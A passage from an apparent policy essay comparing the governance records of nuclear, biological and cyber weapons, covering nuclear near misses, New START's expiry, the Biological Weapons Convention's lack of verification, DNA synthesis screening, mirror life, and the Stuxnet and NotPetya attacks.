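Governments responded to these incidents, but this doesn't prove they became good at preventing new ones. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used American military records to compare two theories. "High reliability" theorists, who had studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, thought organizations could run dangerous systems almost without accidents if they put safety first, used backups, trained constantly and learned from mistakes. The sociologist Charles Perrow, who developed the "normal accidents" theory, argued that in complex, tightly connected systems, small failures will sometimes combine in ways nobody foresaw.

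The lack of any accidental nuclear war seemed to support the high reliability view, but Scott Sagan found many dangerous incidents that normal accident theory explained better. In October 1962, American radar operators mistakenly reported a missile launch from Cuba because a test tape was running as a satellite came into view. In 1979, training data got into the live warning system, which then showed a massive Soviet attack. The Air Force moved such testing to a separate site. That dealt with the cause of the 1979 alarm, but a faulty computer chip set off new false alarms the following year.

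Backups could also create danger. The United States kept a nuclear-armed bomber flying near its radar station at Thule, in Greenland, to confirm whether an attack had destroyed the station. In 1968 the bomber on duty crashed a few miles from the station. If one of its bombs had produced a nuclear explosion, the loss of both the station and the bomber would have looked like an attack.

Scott Sagan also thought organizations had reasons not to learn. People who report their own mistakes may be punished, commanders want to protect their units' reputations, and secrecy keeps one unit's lessons from reaching others.

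Supporters of the high reliability view can cite the same incidents as evidence that the safeguards worked. In 1979, for example, officers checked the satellites and radars and found no sign of missiles. After the Thule crash, the United States stopped flying nuclear-armed bombers on routine alert, which removed one class of accidents. Weapon designers later adopted explosives that are much harder to set off by accident.

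The records partly support both sides. Armed forces have often prevented a known failure from happening again, but there is much less evidence that they can foresee a new one. A shortage of known recent near misses would not settle the question, because governments can keep them secret for decades.

### Warheads and nuclear-armed states

The number of warheads rose for most of the period in which governments were building the institutions.

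| Year | Event | Warheads worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Founding of the IAEA | About 6,000 |
| 1968 | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Nearly 40,000 |
| 1986 | Peak | About 70,300 |
| 2026 | End of the last US–Russian limits | About 12,187 |

The figures for 1986 and 2026 come from *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), and the earlier ones are rounded historical estimates. The total has fallen by 83% since the peak. Kristensen and colleagues point out that most of the reduction happened in the 1990s, just after the Cold War, though officials often credit arms control agreements. Better relations probably explain both the treaties and the cuts. The treaties still mattered, because their inspections let each side reduce its arsenal without having to trust the other's word.

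Warhead numbers are a better measure of how much damage a war could do than of how likely one is. The chance of war could be 20% whether the countries involved have 70,000 warheads or 12,000, and 12,000 is still enough for a global catastrophe.

Nuclear weapons have spread more slowly than many people feared. In 1963, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Nine have them today. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on their territory. Kennedy was describing a possibility, so the gap between his figure and nine doesn't measure what the NPT achieved. Alliances also played a large part. South Korea and Taiwan, for example, abandoned weapons programmes under pressure from the United States, which they relied on for protection. But the treaty gave countries some assurance that their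 neighbours weren't building bombs, and a way to check.

The long decline in the world's total number of nuclear warheads is close to ending. About 9,745 warheads are available for military use, roughly 130 more than a year earlier, and 2,100 to 2,200 are on high alert, according to Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (2026). The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) reports that the number available for use rose in 2025 for the ninth year in a row. The world total is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling about 2,400 retired warheads. Kristensen and Korda think new warheads may soon outnumber those dismantled each year.

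### Whether the gains lasted

New START, the last treaty restricting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It had limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads. The Associated Press (2026) reported that there are now no caps on the two largest arsenals for the first time in more than half a century. The treaty had already lost much of its verification, since inspections stopped in 2020 and regular data exchanges ended in 2023.

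Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the limits informally for another year. Donald Trump at first called this a "good idea", but the United States never formally replied (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). American officials wanted a new treaty that would also cover Russia's short-range weapons and China's growing arsenal. China refused to join talks, arguing that the countries with the largest arsenals should make cuts first. Russia said it would respect the old limits as long as the United States did.

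Such restraint is fragile without inspections. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, told the Senate that Russia could gain a lead if the United States started a race to load more warheads onto existing missiles. Each side therefore has a reason to watch for early signs of cheating, but less information to distinguish cheating from routine maintenance. By August there was still no dialogue on replacing the treaty, according to a source cited in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

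On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", but set out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The dialogue has no timetable, and Putin said the summit declaration set no ambitious goals, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

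The 1985 statement came two years before the first deep cuts. But the five recognized nuclear powers repeated it in January 2022, shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so the words alone are a poor guide to what will follow. A more substantial sign of movement in Shenzhen was that Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts before it joins arms control talks.

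#### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT remains in force, but its members have failed to agree on a final document at three review conferences in a row. At the latest, which ended on 22 May 2026, the United States insisted on a sentence stating that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons, and Iran rejected it. Russia, China and Iran then blocked even a procedural agreement to strengthen future reviews, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

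Countries' obligations and IAEA inspections continue even if a conference fails to agree on a final document. The longer-term threat is that countries without nuclear weapons may decide the bargain is unfair. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear powers, despite their quarrels, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. The next conference is in 2031.

#### Nuclear tests

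Countries have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear explosions, but none has openly done so since North Korea in 2017. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, has 188 signatories. It still isn't in force because nine countries that must ratify it, including the United States, have not done so.

A worldwide network already monitors for nuclear tests, but inspectors can't visit a suspected test site until the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty takes effect. Inspections have become important because the United States accuses China of setting off a nuclear explosion in June 2020 with a force of 10 tons of TNT, about 1/1,500 the force of the Hiroshima bomb. China denies it. The available seismic data are inconclusive, according to *The CTBT at 30* (2026), a speech by Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association and campaigns for the treaty.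 Trump has threatened to resume American testing "on an equal basis".

The monitoring network makes it very hard to hide a large test, and large tests matter most for developing new kinds of warhead. The American mission to the United Nations therefore went too far in October when it called the norm against testing "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). But a ban on explosions of any size can be verified only down to the smallest explosion that inspectors can identify. Better detection could lower that limit, and on 30 September the United States set off conventional explosives underground to improve its ability to spot small tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026).

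#### China's build-up

Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate that China has about 620 warheads, and believe its arsenal is the fastest-growing in the world. China stores nearly all of these warheads separately from their missiles. The Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. China would have to add about 95 warheads a year to reach 1,000 by the start of 2030, or 76 a year to reach it by the end. It added about 20 in 2025.

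American forecasts of China's arsenal have been much too high before. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994. There is more visible evidence this time, including three large new fields of missile silos. But Kristensen and colleagues can account for 620 warheads only by assuming that China made many of them for missiles it is still deploying.

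Outsiders can also check the forecasts against China's supply of bomb material. China's stocks in 2023 were enough for an arsenal of roughly 1,000 warheads, but a much larger one would need new production. By some estimates, two new reactors could yield over 330 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year, enough for about 41 bombs by the IAEA's measure of 8 kilograms per bomb. China says the reactors are for civilian use, but it stopped reporting its stock of separated plutonium to the IAEA after 2017.

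### Why nobody has used nuclear weapons since 1945

The absence of nuclear war since 1945 doesn't by itself show what prevented it. Treaties can't explain the early decades, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect 25 years after Nagasaki and doesn't forbid the use of nuclear weapons. A 2017 treaty does, but no nuclear-armed country has joined it. Treaties have probably helped mainly by limiting how many governments could decide to use nuclear weapons.

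Deterrence is a better explanation for restraint between nuclear-armed rivals, because each knows the other could retaliate. The United States and the Soviet Union fought each other's allies for decades while avoiding direct war. But deterrence doesn't easily explain why the United States accepted defeat in Vietnam, or the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, without using nuclear weapons against an enemy that had none. Israel's nuclear weapons also didn't stop Egypt and Syria from attacking it in 1973.

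The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that leaders came to regard using nuclear weapons as morally unthinkable. The change in how leaders spoke fits her argument. In 1955 President Eisenhower said he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons "just exactly as you would use a bullet", and an American president would be unlikely to say that now. But leaders may also have held back because they lacked suitable targets or feared setting a precedent.

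Americans seem less firmly opposed to using nuclear weapons than a taboo would imply. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to choose between a nuclear and a conventional strike on a terrorist group's nuclear laboratory. When both were equally likely to succeed, about a fifth preferred the nuclear strike. When the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed, about half did. Leaders may be more reluctant than survey respondents, who don't bear a president's responsibility.

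Neither deterrence nor a taboo offers much protection from a false alarm, since an officer who believes that missiles are on their way may think both have failed. In those cases luck may have mattered most. Suppose there have been ten serious crises or false alarms. If each carried a 5% chance of nuclear war, the chance of avoiding war was 60%, so it took no remarkable luck. If each carried a 20% chance, the chance of getting through all ten was 11%. Historians disagree about how close each case came to nuclear war, so they can't say how lucky the world has been.

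These explanations are compatible, and each seems strongest for a different danger: deterrence for a deliberate attack on a nuclear-armed rival, the taboo for an attack on a country without nuclear weapons, and treaties for the spread of weapons to new countries. The institutions offer the least assurance against accidental war.

### Four facts for comparison

The same four questions can be put to biological and cyber weapons.

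| Question | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| How long from the first demonstration to the first binding global treaty? | 18 years, from the first test in 1945 to the partial test ban in 1963. The NPT came 5 years later. |
| Is there verification? | Yes for declared civil material in NPT members without nuclear weapons. No inspectors now check American or Russian warhead numbers. |
| What came from earlier regimes? | Very little. The 1925 Geneva Protocol was a precedent for banning the use of a type of weapon, but it had no inspectors. |
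| Did measured danger fall and stay down? | Partly. Total warheads are 83% below their peak, but the number available for use has risen every year since 2017. |

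## The biological record

Diplomats who set out to ban biological weapons around 1970 copied several clauses almost word for word from the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 but left out its inspections. The controls that scientists and research funders later added on laboratories and their suppliers drew much less on nuclear arms control.

### From the Geneva Protocol to Nixon

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 forbids countries to use poison gas or "bacteriological methods of warfare" against each other. It was mainly a response to the gas attacks of the First World War. Countries could still make and store the weapons, and many joined on condition that they could retaliate in kind, which turned the ban into a promise not to strike first. Japan signed the protocol but didn't ratify it until 1970, and its army spread plague in China during the Second World War. Britain, the United States and the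 Soviet Union also developed biological weapons.

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. He asked for nothing in return. Nuclear weapons made the decision easier. According to his speechwriter William Safire, Nixon said that if anyone used germs against the United States, "we'll nuke 'em." The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had argued to officials that it was not in the interest of a country with nuclear weapons to pioneer a cheap weapon that poorer countries could copy. Military planners also doubted that they could rely on weapons that act slowly and depend on the weather.

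Britain had dropped its offensive biological programme in the 1950s, as it acquired nuclear weapons. But the Soviet Union expanded its programme while it had thousands of nuclear warheads, so having them is not enough to make a government give up biological weapons. Nixon's reasoning also does not apply to a country without nuclear weapons, which might want biological weapons as a cheaper substitute.

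### A ban without inspection

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975. Members may not develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. The ban applies however the germs or toxins are made, so its text already covered engineered pathogens when scientists published the first experiment joining DNA from different organisms later in 1972.

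Three clauses of the Biological Weapons Convention come from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. One commits members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge for peaceful uses, another lets a member withdraw on three months' notice, and the third requires a review conference after five years. The convention has no counterpart to the nuclear treaty's article on safeguards. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation, including one into its own conduct.

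Negotiators accepted a ban without inspections partly because checking compliance looked hopeless. A vaccine factory and a weapons factory can use much the same equipment, and a country can destroy its stock and grow a new one. Western governments also thought biological weapons were so unreliable that a country would gain little by cheating.

Soviet leaders evidently disagreed. In the early 1970s they set up Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. Biopreparat and the military's own institutes came to employ tens of thousands of people and prepared to produce anthrax, plague and smallpox on an industrial scale. This was probably the largest biological weapons programme in history, and most of its growth came after the Soviet Union had signed the ban. Ken Alibek, once Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans were cheating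 too, a belief that inspections might have corrected.

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States questioned that explanation in 1980 but never took the matter to the Security Council, and specialists disagreed about it for years. Matthew Meselson, whose team later investigated the outbreak, found the Soviet account plausible in the 1980s. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible. Meselson's team then traced where the victims had been in the days before they fell ill and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the facility.

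It therefore took 13 years to establish what had happened in a city of more than a million people. Even a prompt confession might not have proved a violation, because the convention allows defensive research on anthrax and the leak may have been small. Showing that the facility made weapons would have required someone to go inside and compare its capacity with what any peaceful work would need.

The programme became known mainly through defectors, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Alibek in 1992. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's sites, but the visits stopped within a few years and never included the Russian military's laboratories. The US State Department still accuses Russia of having an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

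The convention thus failed with one of its most important members. It is less certain that inspectors would have caught the Soviet Union, since Iraq hid nuclear weapons work from the IAEA.

### The protocol that failed in 2001

In 1995, members began negotiating a protocol that would add verification. By March 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had a compromise text of about 200 pages. It would require countries to declare their most relevant facilities, such as biodefence laboratories. Staff of a new international organization would visit some of these at random, and a member could request an investigation of a suspicious site or outbreak.

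The United States rejected the text in July 2001. Its officials argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and would expose biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. The talks required consensus, so they collapsed. Other governments had also resisted parts of the text. Iran, for example, wanted looser export controls, and Russia wanted lists of agents and threshold quantities, which critics feared would create loopholes.

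The technical argument against the protocol is that inspections would raise too many false alarms. Suppose that 1,000 facilities have the equipment to make weapons, and five do. If a visit raises suspicion at half of those five, and wrongly at 5% of the others, inspectors will suspect about 52 sites, of which only two or three are guilty. A clean report would also be weak evidence of innocence, since half of the guilty sites would get one.

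Supporters could answer that inspectors don't have to settle a case in one visit. If a secret site ran a 20% risk of exposure each year, the chance of exposure within ten years would be 89%. The Soviet programme lasted about twenty years at dozens of sites. After the Gulf War, UN inspectors found that Iraq had imported far more nutrient for growing bacteria than its hospitals could use, and that many tonnes were missing. Iraq admitted in 1995 that it had made biological weapons. The inspectors' method was close to nuclear accounting, but it tracked supplies instead of germs. However, the inspectors in Iraq had powers that only a defeated country would accept, and the protocol offered nothing like them.

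Later that year, someone posted anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's own biodefence laboratory. A protocol designed to find secret state programmes would probably not have stopped an employee working in a lawful programme.

#### The convention in 2026

The Biological Weapons Convention has nearly 190 members but still has no inspectors. Its support unit began in 2006 with a staff of three, whereas the IAEA employs about 2,500 people. Members have asked each other for annual reports on their laboratories and disease outbreaks since the 1980s, but many don't send them.

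A Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) working group has been discussing reforms, including verification, ahead of a review conference in 2027. After its August session, the group had five negotiating days left, according to *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers. Delegates had made progress on a body to follow scientific developments but remained divided over export controls. Some wanted easier access to materials and expertise for peaceful purposes, while others wanted to keep the right to refuse risky transfers. The dispute stems partly from a clause promising a full exchange, which the convention took from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

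On 7 December, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned the group that the convention has no way to verify compliance and no permanent body to assess new science (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). Twenty-five years after the protocol failed, countries look much closer to agreeing on the scientific body than on verification.

### Asilomar and laboratory safety

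Scientists began restraining their own work because they feared accidents. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to pause some experiments that combined genes from different organisms. Robert Pollack, a biologist who had earlier urged Berg to reconsider one of his own experiments, said the field was in a "pre-Hiroshima situation".

About 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume most recombinant DNA experiments under precautions that matched the estimated danger, and to put off the most hazardous ones. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this approach into rules for the research it funded, and it relaxed them within a few years as the feared accidents did not happen.

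Asilomar showed that scientists could pause quickly and then adjust their rules to the evidence. But the participants were largely judging their own field, the organizers kept biological weapons off the agenda, and the NIH rules didn't bind private companies. Pollack's remark suggests that the memory of the atomic bomb gave biologists a reason to act early, but no guidance on how to run a laboratory.

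Safety staff at Fort Detrick, the centre of American germ warfare research until 1969, had spent decades developing sealed cabinets and other ways to protect workers. American health agencies built on this experience when they published a standard set of four biosafety levels in 1984. Level 1 suits a teaching laboratory, and level 4 is for the most dangerous pathogens, which staff handle in sealed cabinets or while wearing pressurized suits.

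Many countries now use similar biosafety levels, but no treaty requires them and no international body inspects laboratories against them. Within a year of the end of the 2003 SARS outbreak, researchers caught the virus in laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing, where people didn't always follow the safety rules.

### The dispute over enhanced pathogens

In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States announced that they had made bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board first asked journals to withhold the details, then supported publishing revised versions, and both papers appeared in 2012. Supporters of such research say it helps health agencies recognize dangerous strains and prepare vaccines. Opponents fear that an escaped virus could start the kind of pandemic the research is meant to prevent.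 Risk estimates differed so widely that they did little to settle the debate.

The US government issued oversight policies in 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024, and from 2014 to 2017 it paused funding for some gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger properties. In May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous research of this kind and called for a stricter policy.

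*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July, replaces all four earlier policies. It prohibits federal funding for research that is likely to produce any of seven outcomes, such as a more transmissible pathogen or a revived extinct one, if the result could seriously harm society. A single national board will review borderline projects and may check up to a quarter of researchers' statements that their work is harmless. A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

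The ban is not absolute. Under a footnote, reviewers must still weigh benefits for medical countermeasures against the possible harm, a judgment that people have disputed since 2011. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long favoured stricter controls, thinks the policy could prove too loose or too strict, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026). Forty projects that NIH paused in 2025 remain on hold. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The American Society for Microbiology objects that the policy's broad categories will weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

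The policy doesn't prohibit privately funded work, and the government says it would need new legislation to do so. It also exempts most purely computational research, even the design of new biological agents, although AI has helped beginners most with work at a computer.

### Screening DNA orders

The supply of made-to-order DNA is biology's closest equivalent to the uranium enrichment bottleneck. A supplier can check the customer's identity and compare each order with known dangerous sequences. Unlike nuclear accounting, this screening doesn't depend on measuring a stock of material.

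According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), the US government issued voluntary guidance on nucleic acid screening in 2010 and revised it in 2023, and an executive order then made screening a condition of research funding. The May 2025 order told agencies to revise or replace the new framework, which left the rules unclear for a time.

According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the replacement arrived on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. Recipients of federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening systems instead of relying on suppliers' claims, and new machines must block any job that an approved system hasn't authorized. The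 rules take full effect in October 2027.

This adds verification to a field that had relied on trust, but it covers only buyers with federal money. Suppliers that serve only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. Biosecurity specialists quoted in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) point to other gaps. Kevin Esvelt notes that a customer can split purchases between suppliers so that none of them sees the whole. Gigi Gronvall adds that the policy doesn't cover machines already in use, and that people can alter pathogens without synthetic DNA. It is also unclear whether NIST will get enough money for the job.

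Congress could close the largest gap. The U.S. Senate's bipartisan *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would direct the Commerce Department to write binding rules, and the House has a similar bill. Neither has become law. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have their own initiatives. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread abroad without a treaty because foreign suppliers want access to the American market. That would be faster than the convention has been, but it would give little protection against suppliers that don't sell to Americans.

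### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and life uses mostly one form of each. "Mirror life" would be an organism built from the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, but *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein and colleagues, 2026) says scientists might be able to in 10 to 30 years.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and urged researchers not to create them. Some of the 38 had hoped to build mirror cells themselves, including the biologist Kate Adamala, who had already given up her work towards one. Scientists discussed the warning at several international meetings, including one at Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary of the original conference. The American policy of July 2026 barred federal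 agencies from funding the creation of mirror organisms.

There is some evidence of learning. The return to Asilomar was deliberate, and the 38 included David Relman, who had served on the American advisory board during the bird flu dispute. The warning also came much earlier than in previous cases. Berg's group called for a pause about two years after the first gene-combining experiments, and the public argument over enhanced bird flu began only after scientists had made the viruses.

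But mirror life is an easy case for restraint. No army is known to want it, and no industry and hardly any careers depend on it. Researchers can also pursue many of the likely benefits, such as longer-lasting medicines, with mirror molecules that aren't alive. The main difficulty is deciding which of those molecules bring researchers too close to making a living cell. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that preventing mirror life is proving difficult despite wide agreement that nobody should make it. According to Huxiu, no government had passed a law against the research by September 2026, and some scientists opposed a ban at this stage. This restraint won't be seriously tested until a laboratory is close to succeeding.

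### Four facts for comparison

There is no measure of biological weapons comparable to a count of nuclear warheads. A rough substitute is the number of countries that American officials suspected of having a biological weapons programme. It rose from about four in the early 1970s, before the Biological Weapons Convention took effect, to at least ten by the late 1980s. In its recent reports, the State Department accuses only Russia and North Korea of having a programme, though it raises concerns about other countries. These are intelligence judgments, and Western governments badly underestimated the Soviet programme while it was running. The count also leaves out individuals and small groups, whose access to the tools of biology has grown.

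Guterres credits the Biological Weapons Convention with helping to prevent a catastrophe for more than fifty years. It may have helped by making germ weapons disreputable, but the Soviet Union violated it for about the first third of that time. Armies probably also held back because they doubted the weapons were useful.

| Question | Biological weapons |
|---|---|
| How long from the first demonstration to the first binding global treaty? | About 10 years, from German sabotage with animal diseases in the First World War to the 1925 ban on use. The ban on possession came 47 years later, just before genetic engineering began. |
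| Is there verification? | None under the convention. The United States is introducing checks on DNA suppliers, but only for buyers with federal funding. |
| What came from earlier regimes? | Treaty clauses from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but not its inspections. Nuclear deterrence made American renunciation easier, and laboratory safety drew on germ warfare research. |
| Did measured danger fall and stay down? | Unknown. Fewer countries are under suspicion than in the late 1980s, but nobody can verify the count, and more people have the relevant skills and equipment. |

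## The cyber record

Many of the people who first tried to govern cyber conflict had worked on nuclear weapons, and they borrowed nuclear ideas. American strategists had half a century of theory about nuclear deterrence but hardly any about computer networks. Russia raised the subject of cyber conflict in the United Nations disarmament committee in 1998. In 2013, the United States and Russia agreed to warn each other about cyber incidents through the nuclear risk centres they had planned in 1987. The Obama administration did so in October 2016, when it warned Russia against interfering in the American election. The same equipment and staff handled both nuclear and cyber messages, so the carry-over was literal, though nobody can tell whether the warning prevented anything.

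### Stuxnet and NotPetya

Stuxnet, a program that security researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Press reports attribute it to the United States and Israel, which have never acknowledged it. Outsiders could estimate the damage because IAEA inspectors were visiting the plant. Around the end of 2009, Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges. Estimates of the delay to the Iranian programme range from almost none to about two years. Stuxnet also infected around 100,000 computers but damaged almost none of them.

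NotPetya was much less selective. Russian military hackers released it in Ukraine in June 2017. It looked like ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, but paying could not recover the files. Within hours it had spread to companies around the world. The drug maker Merck lost about $870 million, the delivery company FedEx about $400 million and the shipping company Maersk up to $300 million. The White House put the total damage at more than $10 billion. Staff at Chernobyl had to measure radiation with hand-held devices. Rosneft, Russia's state oil company, also reported an attack.

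### Nye's nuclear lessons

In *Nuclear Lessons for Cyber Security?*, the political scientist Joseph Nye (2011) wrote that nuclear and cyber technology were vastly different but that governments might learn about them in similar ways. He judged thinking about cyber strategy in 2011 to be roughly as advanced as thinking about nuclear strategy in 1950. Another fifteen years of attacks now let researchers check his comparisons.

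Nuclear deterrence depends mainly on the threat of retaliation. Nye argued that two other kinds of deterrence can work in cyberspace even when nobody knows who the attacker is. One is "denial", which means making attacks unlikely to succeed. Suppose an attack costs $100,000 and has a 20% chance of earning $1 million. The attacker gains $100,000 on average. If better defences cut the chance of success to 5%, the attacker loses $50,000 on average and has no reason to try. Denial should work better against thieves than against a government at war, which may not care about the cost.

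The other is "entanglement", which means that an attacker would suffer from the damage too. China, for example, would lose a lot of trade if it crippled the American economy. NotPetya counts against this idea, since the risk to Russian companies didn't stop the Russian military from releasing it. Perhaps the hackers didn't foresee how far it would spread. Nye (2017) warned in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* that nuclear analogies are misleading, because nuclear deterrence aims to prevent every attack and no government expects that of cyber deterrence.

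Identifying attackers has been slow but possible. Satellites can detect a missile launch within minutes, whereas the American and British governments took eight months to publicly blame Russia for NotPetya. Punishing attackers has been harder. In 2020, American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya and other attacks, but they were out of reach in Russia.

#### Counting weapons

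The nuclear analogy fails almost completely for counting weapons. A cyber weapon is information, so, as with a biological virus, someone can steal a copy without leaving anything missing from the stockpile. In April 2017, an unidentified group published hacking tools it had taken from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic spying agency, which still had its own copies. NotPetya's makers used one of the tools two months later.

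A government that showed a cyber weapon to an inspector would also risk losing it, because many of these weapons depend on a flaw that the target's owner doesn't know about. Nye thought cyber arms treaties would be impossible to verify, and no government has since found a way. Diplomats have therefore tried to limit how countries use cyber weapons rather than which ones they own, much as the Geneva Protocol did for chemical and biological weapons.

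#### First use

A rule against first use is hard to define for cyber attacks because their damage ranges from a defaced website to a power station shutdown, whereas any nuclear explosion crosses an obvious line. The rule would also come too late, because states have already used cyber attacks. Nye reports in *Normative restraints on cyber conflict* that non-profit groups had listed hundreds of state-sponsored attacks by about twenty countries in a single decade.

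Stuxnet is sometimes compared to Hiroshima because it was the first well-known cyber attack to destroy machinery on such a scale. No government has used a nuclear weapon since August 1945, but the destructive NotPetya attack came only seven years after researchers discovered Stuxnet. Governments have shown some restraint, since none is known to have killed large numbers of people with a cyber attack. As with nuclear weapons, it is hard to say whether morality, fear of retaliation or a lack of good opportunities explains this.

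#### Slow learning

Nye's most hopeful comparison was that the United States and the Soviet Union made few formal agreements on nuclear weapons before the third decade of the nuclear age, and in 2011 the World Wide Web was only about two decades old. He expected governments to cooperate first against criminals and terrorists, as they have so far, and later perhaps to limit their own attacks.

He also thought that repeated bargaining might limit espionage even without an enforceable treaty. In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would not steal trade secrets to help their companies. In 2013, the security company FireEye saw dozens of break-ins a month by the Chinese groups it tracked. By mid-2016 it saw fewer than ten a month, but much of the drop came before the agreement. By late 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement.

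People should be able to learn faster about cyber attacks than about nuclear war, because there have been so many more of them. Nye quotes Alain Enthoven, a civilian official who told a general in the 1960s, "I have fought just as many nuclear wars as you have." Companies, however, have often kept quiet about cyber break-ins to protect their share prices, so much of the experience never reached other defenders. The European Union now requires many important companies to give a first warning of serious incidents within 24 hours.

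### Patches and private owners

A government can order its own missile crews to follow a new procedure, but most of the computers that need protection belong to private companies. Nye writes that even American military communications travelled mainly over civilian networks. The companies tend to spend too little on security because, as Manheim notes, others bear much of the loss from a failure.

Cyber defenders, unlike nuclear defenders, can often remove the weakness that a weapon depends on. Microsoft released a patch for the flaw that the NSA tool exploited 105 days before NotPetya. If owners patched half of the remaining machines every 30 days, about 9% would still be exposed after 105 days. A company with 50 computers would then have a 99% chance of having at least one exposed, assuming each machine's chance is independent. NotPetya could also spread from an unpatched machine to patched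 ones on the same network, so one careless department could endanger a whole company.

The NSA had reportedly used the flaw for more than five years before it warned Microsoft. A government that keeps a flaw secret so it can attack others leaves its own citizens exposed to anyone else who finds or steals it. This tradeoff has no close equivalent with nuclear weapons, since dismantling an American warhead doesn't make American cities harder to destroy.

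### Treaties against crime

The Budapest Convention, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in November 2001, was the first international treaty on cybercrime. Parties must outlaw offences such as breaking into computers and must help each other collect electronic evidence. Membership has grown far beyond Europe, and CADE's *Papua New Guinea joins Budapest Convention on cybercrime* (2026) counts 82 parties. The Council of Europe says that 134 states had criminal laws in line with the convention by December 2025, compared with 70 in 2013.

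Russia and China never joined. Russia instead pressed for a United Nations treaty, and the General Assembly adopted one in December 2024. Russia had wanted the treaty to cover "extremism" and "subversion", but it covers hacking and fraud, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*. Russia now plans to ratify it with reservations.

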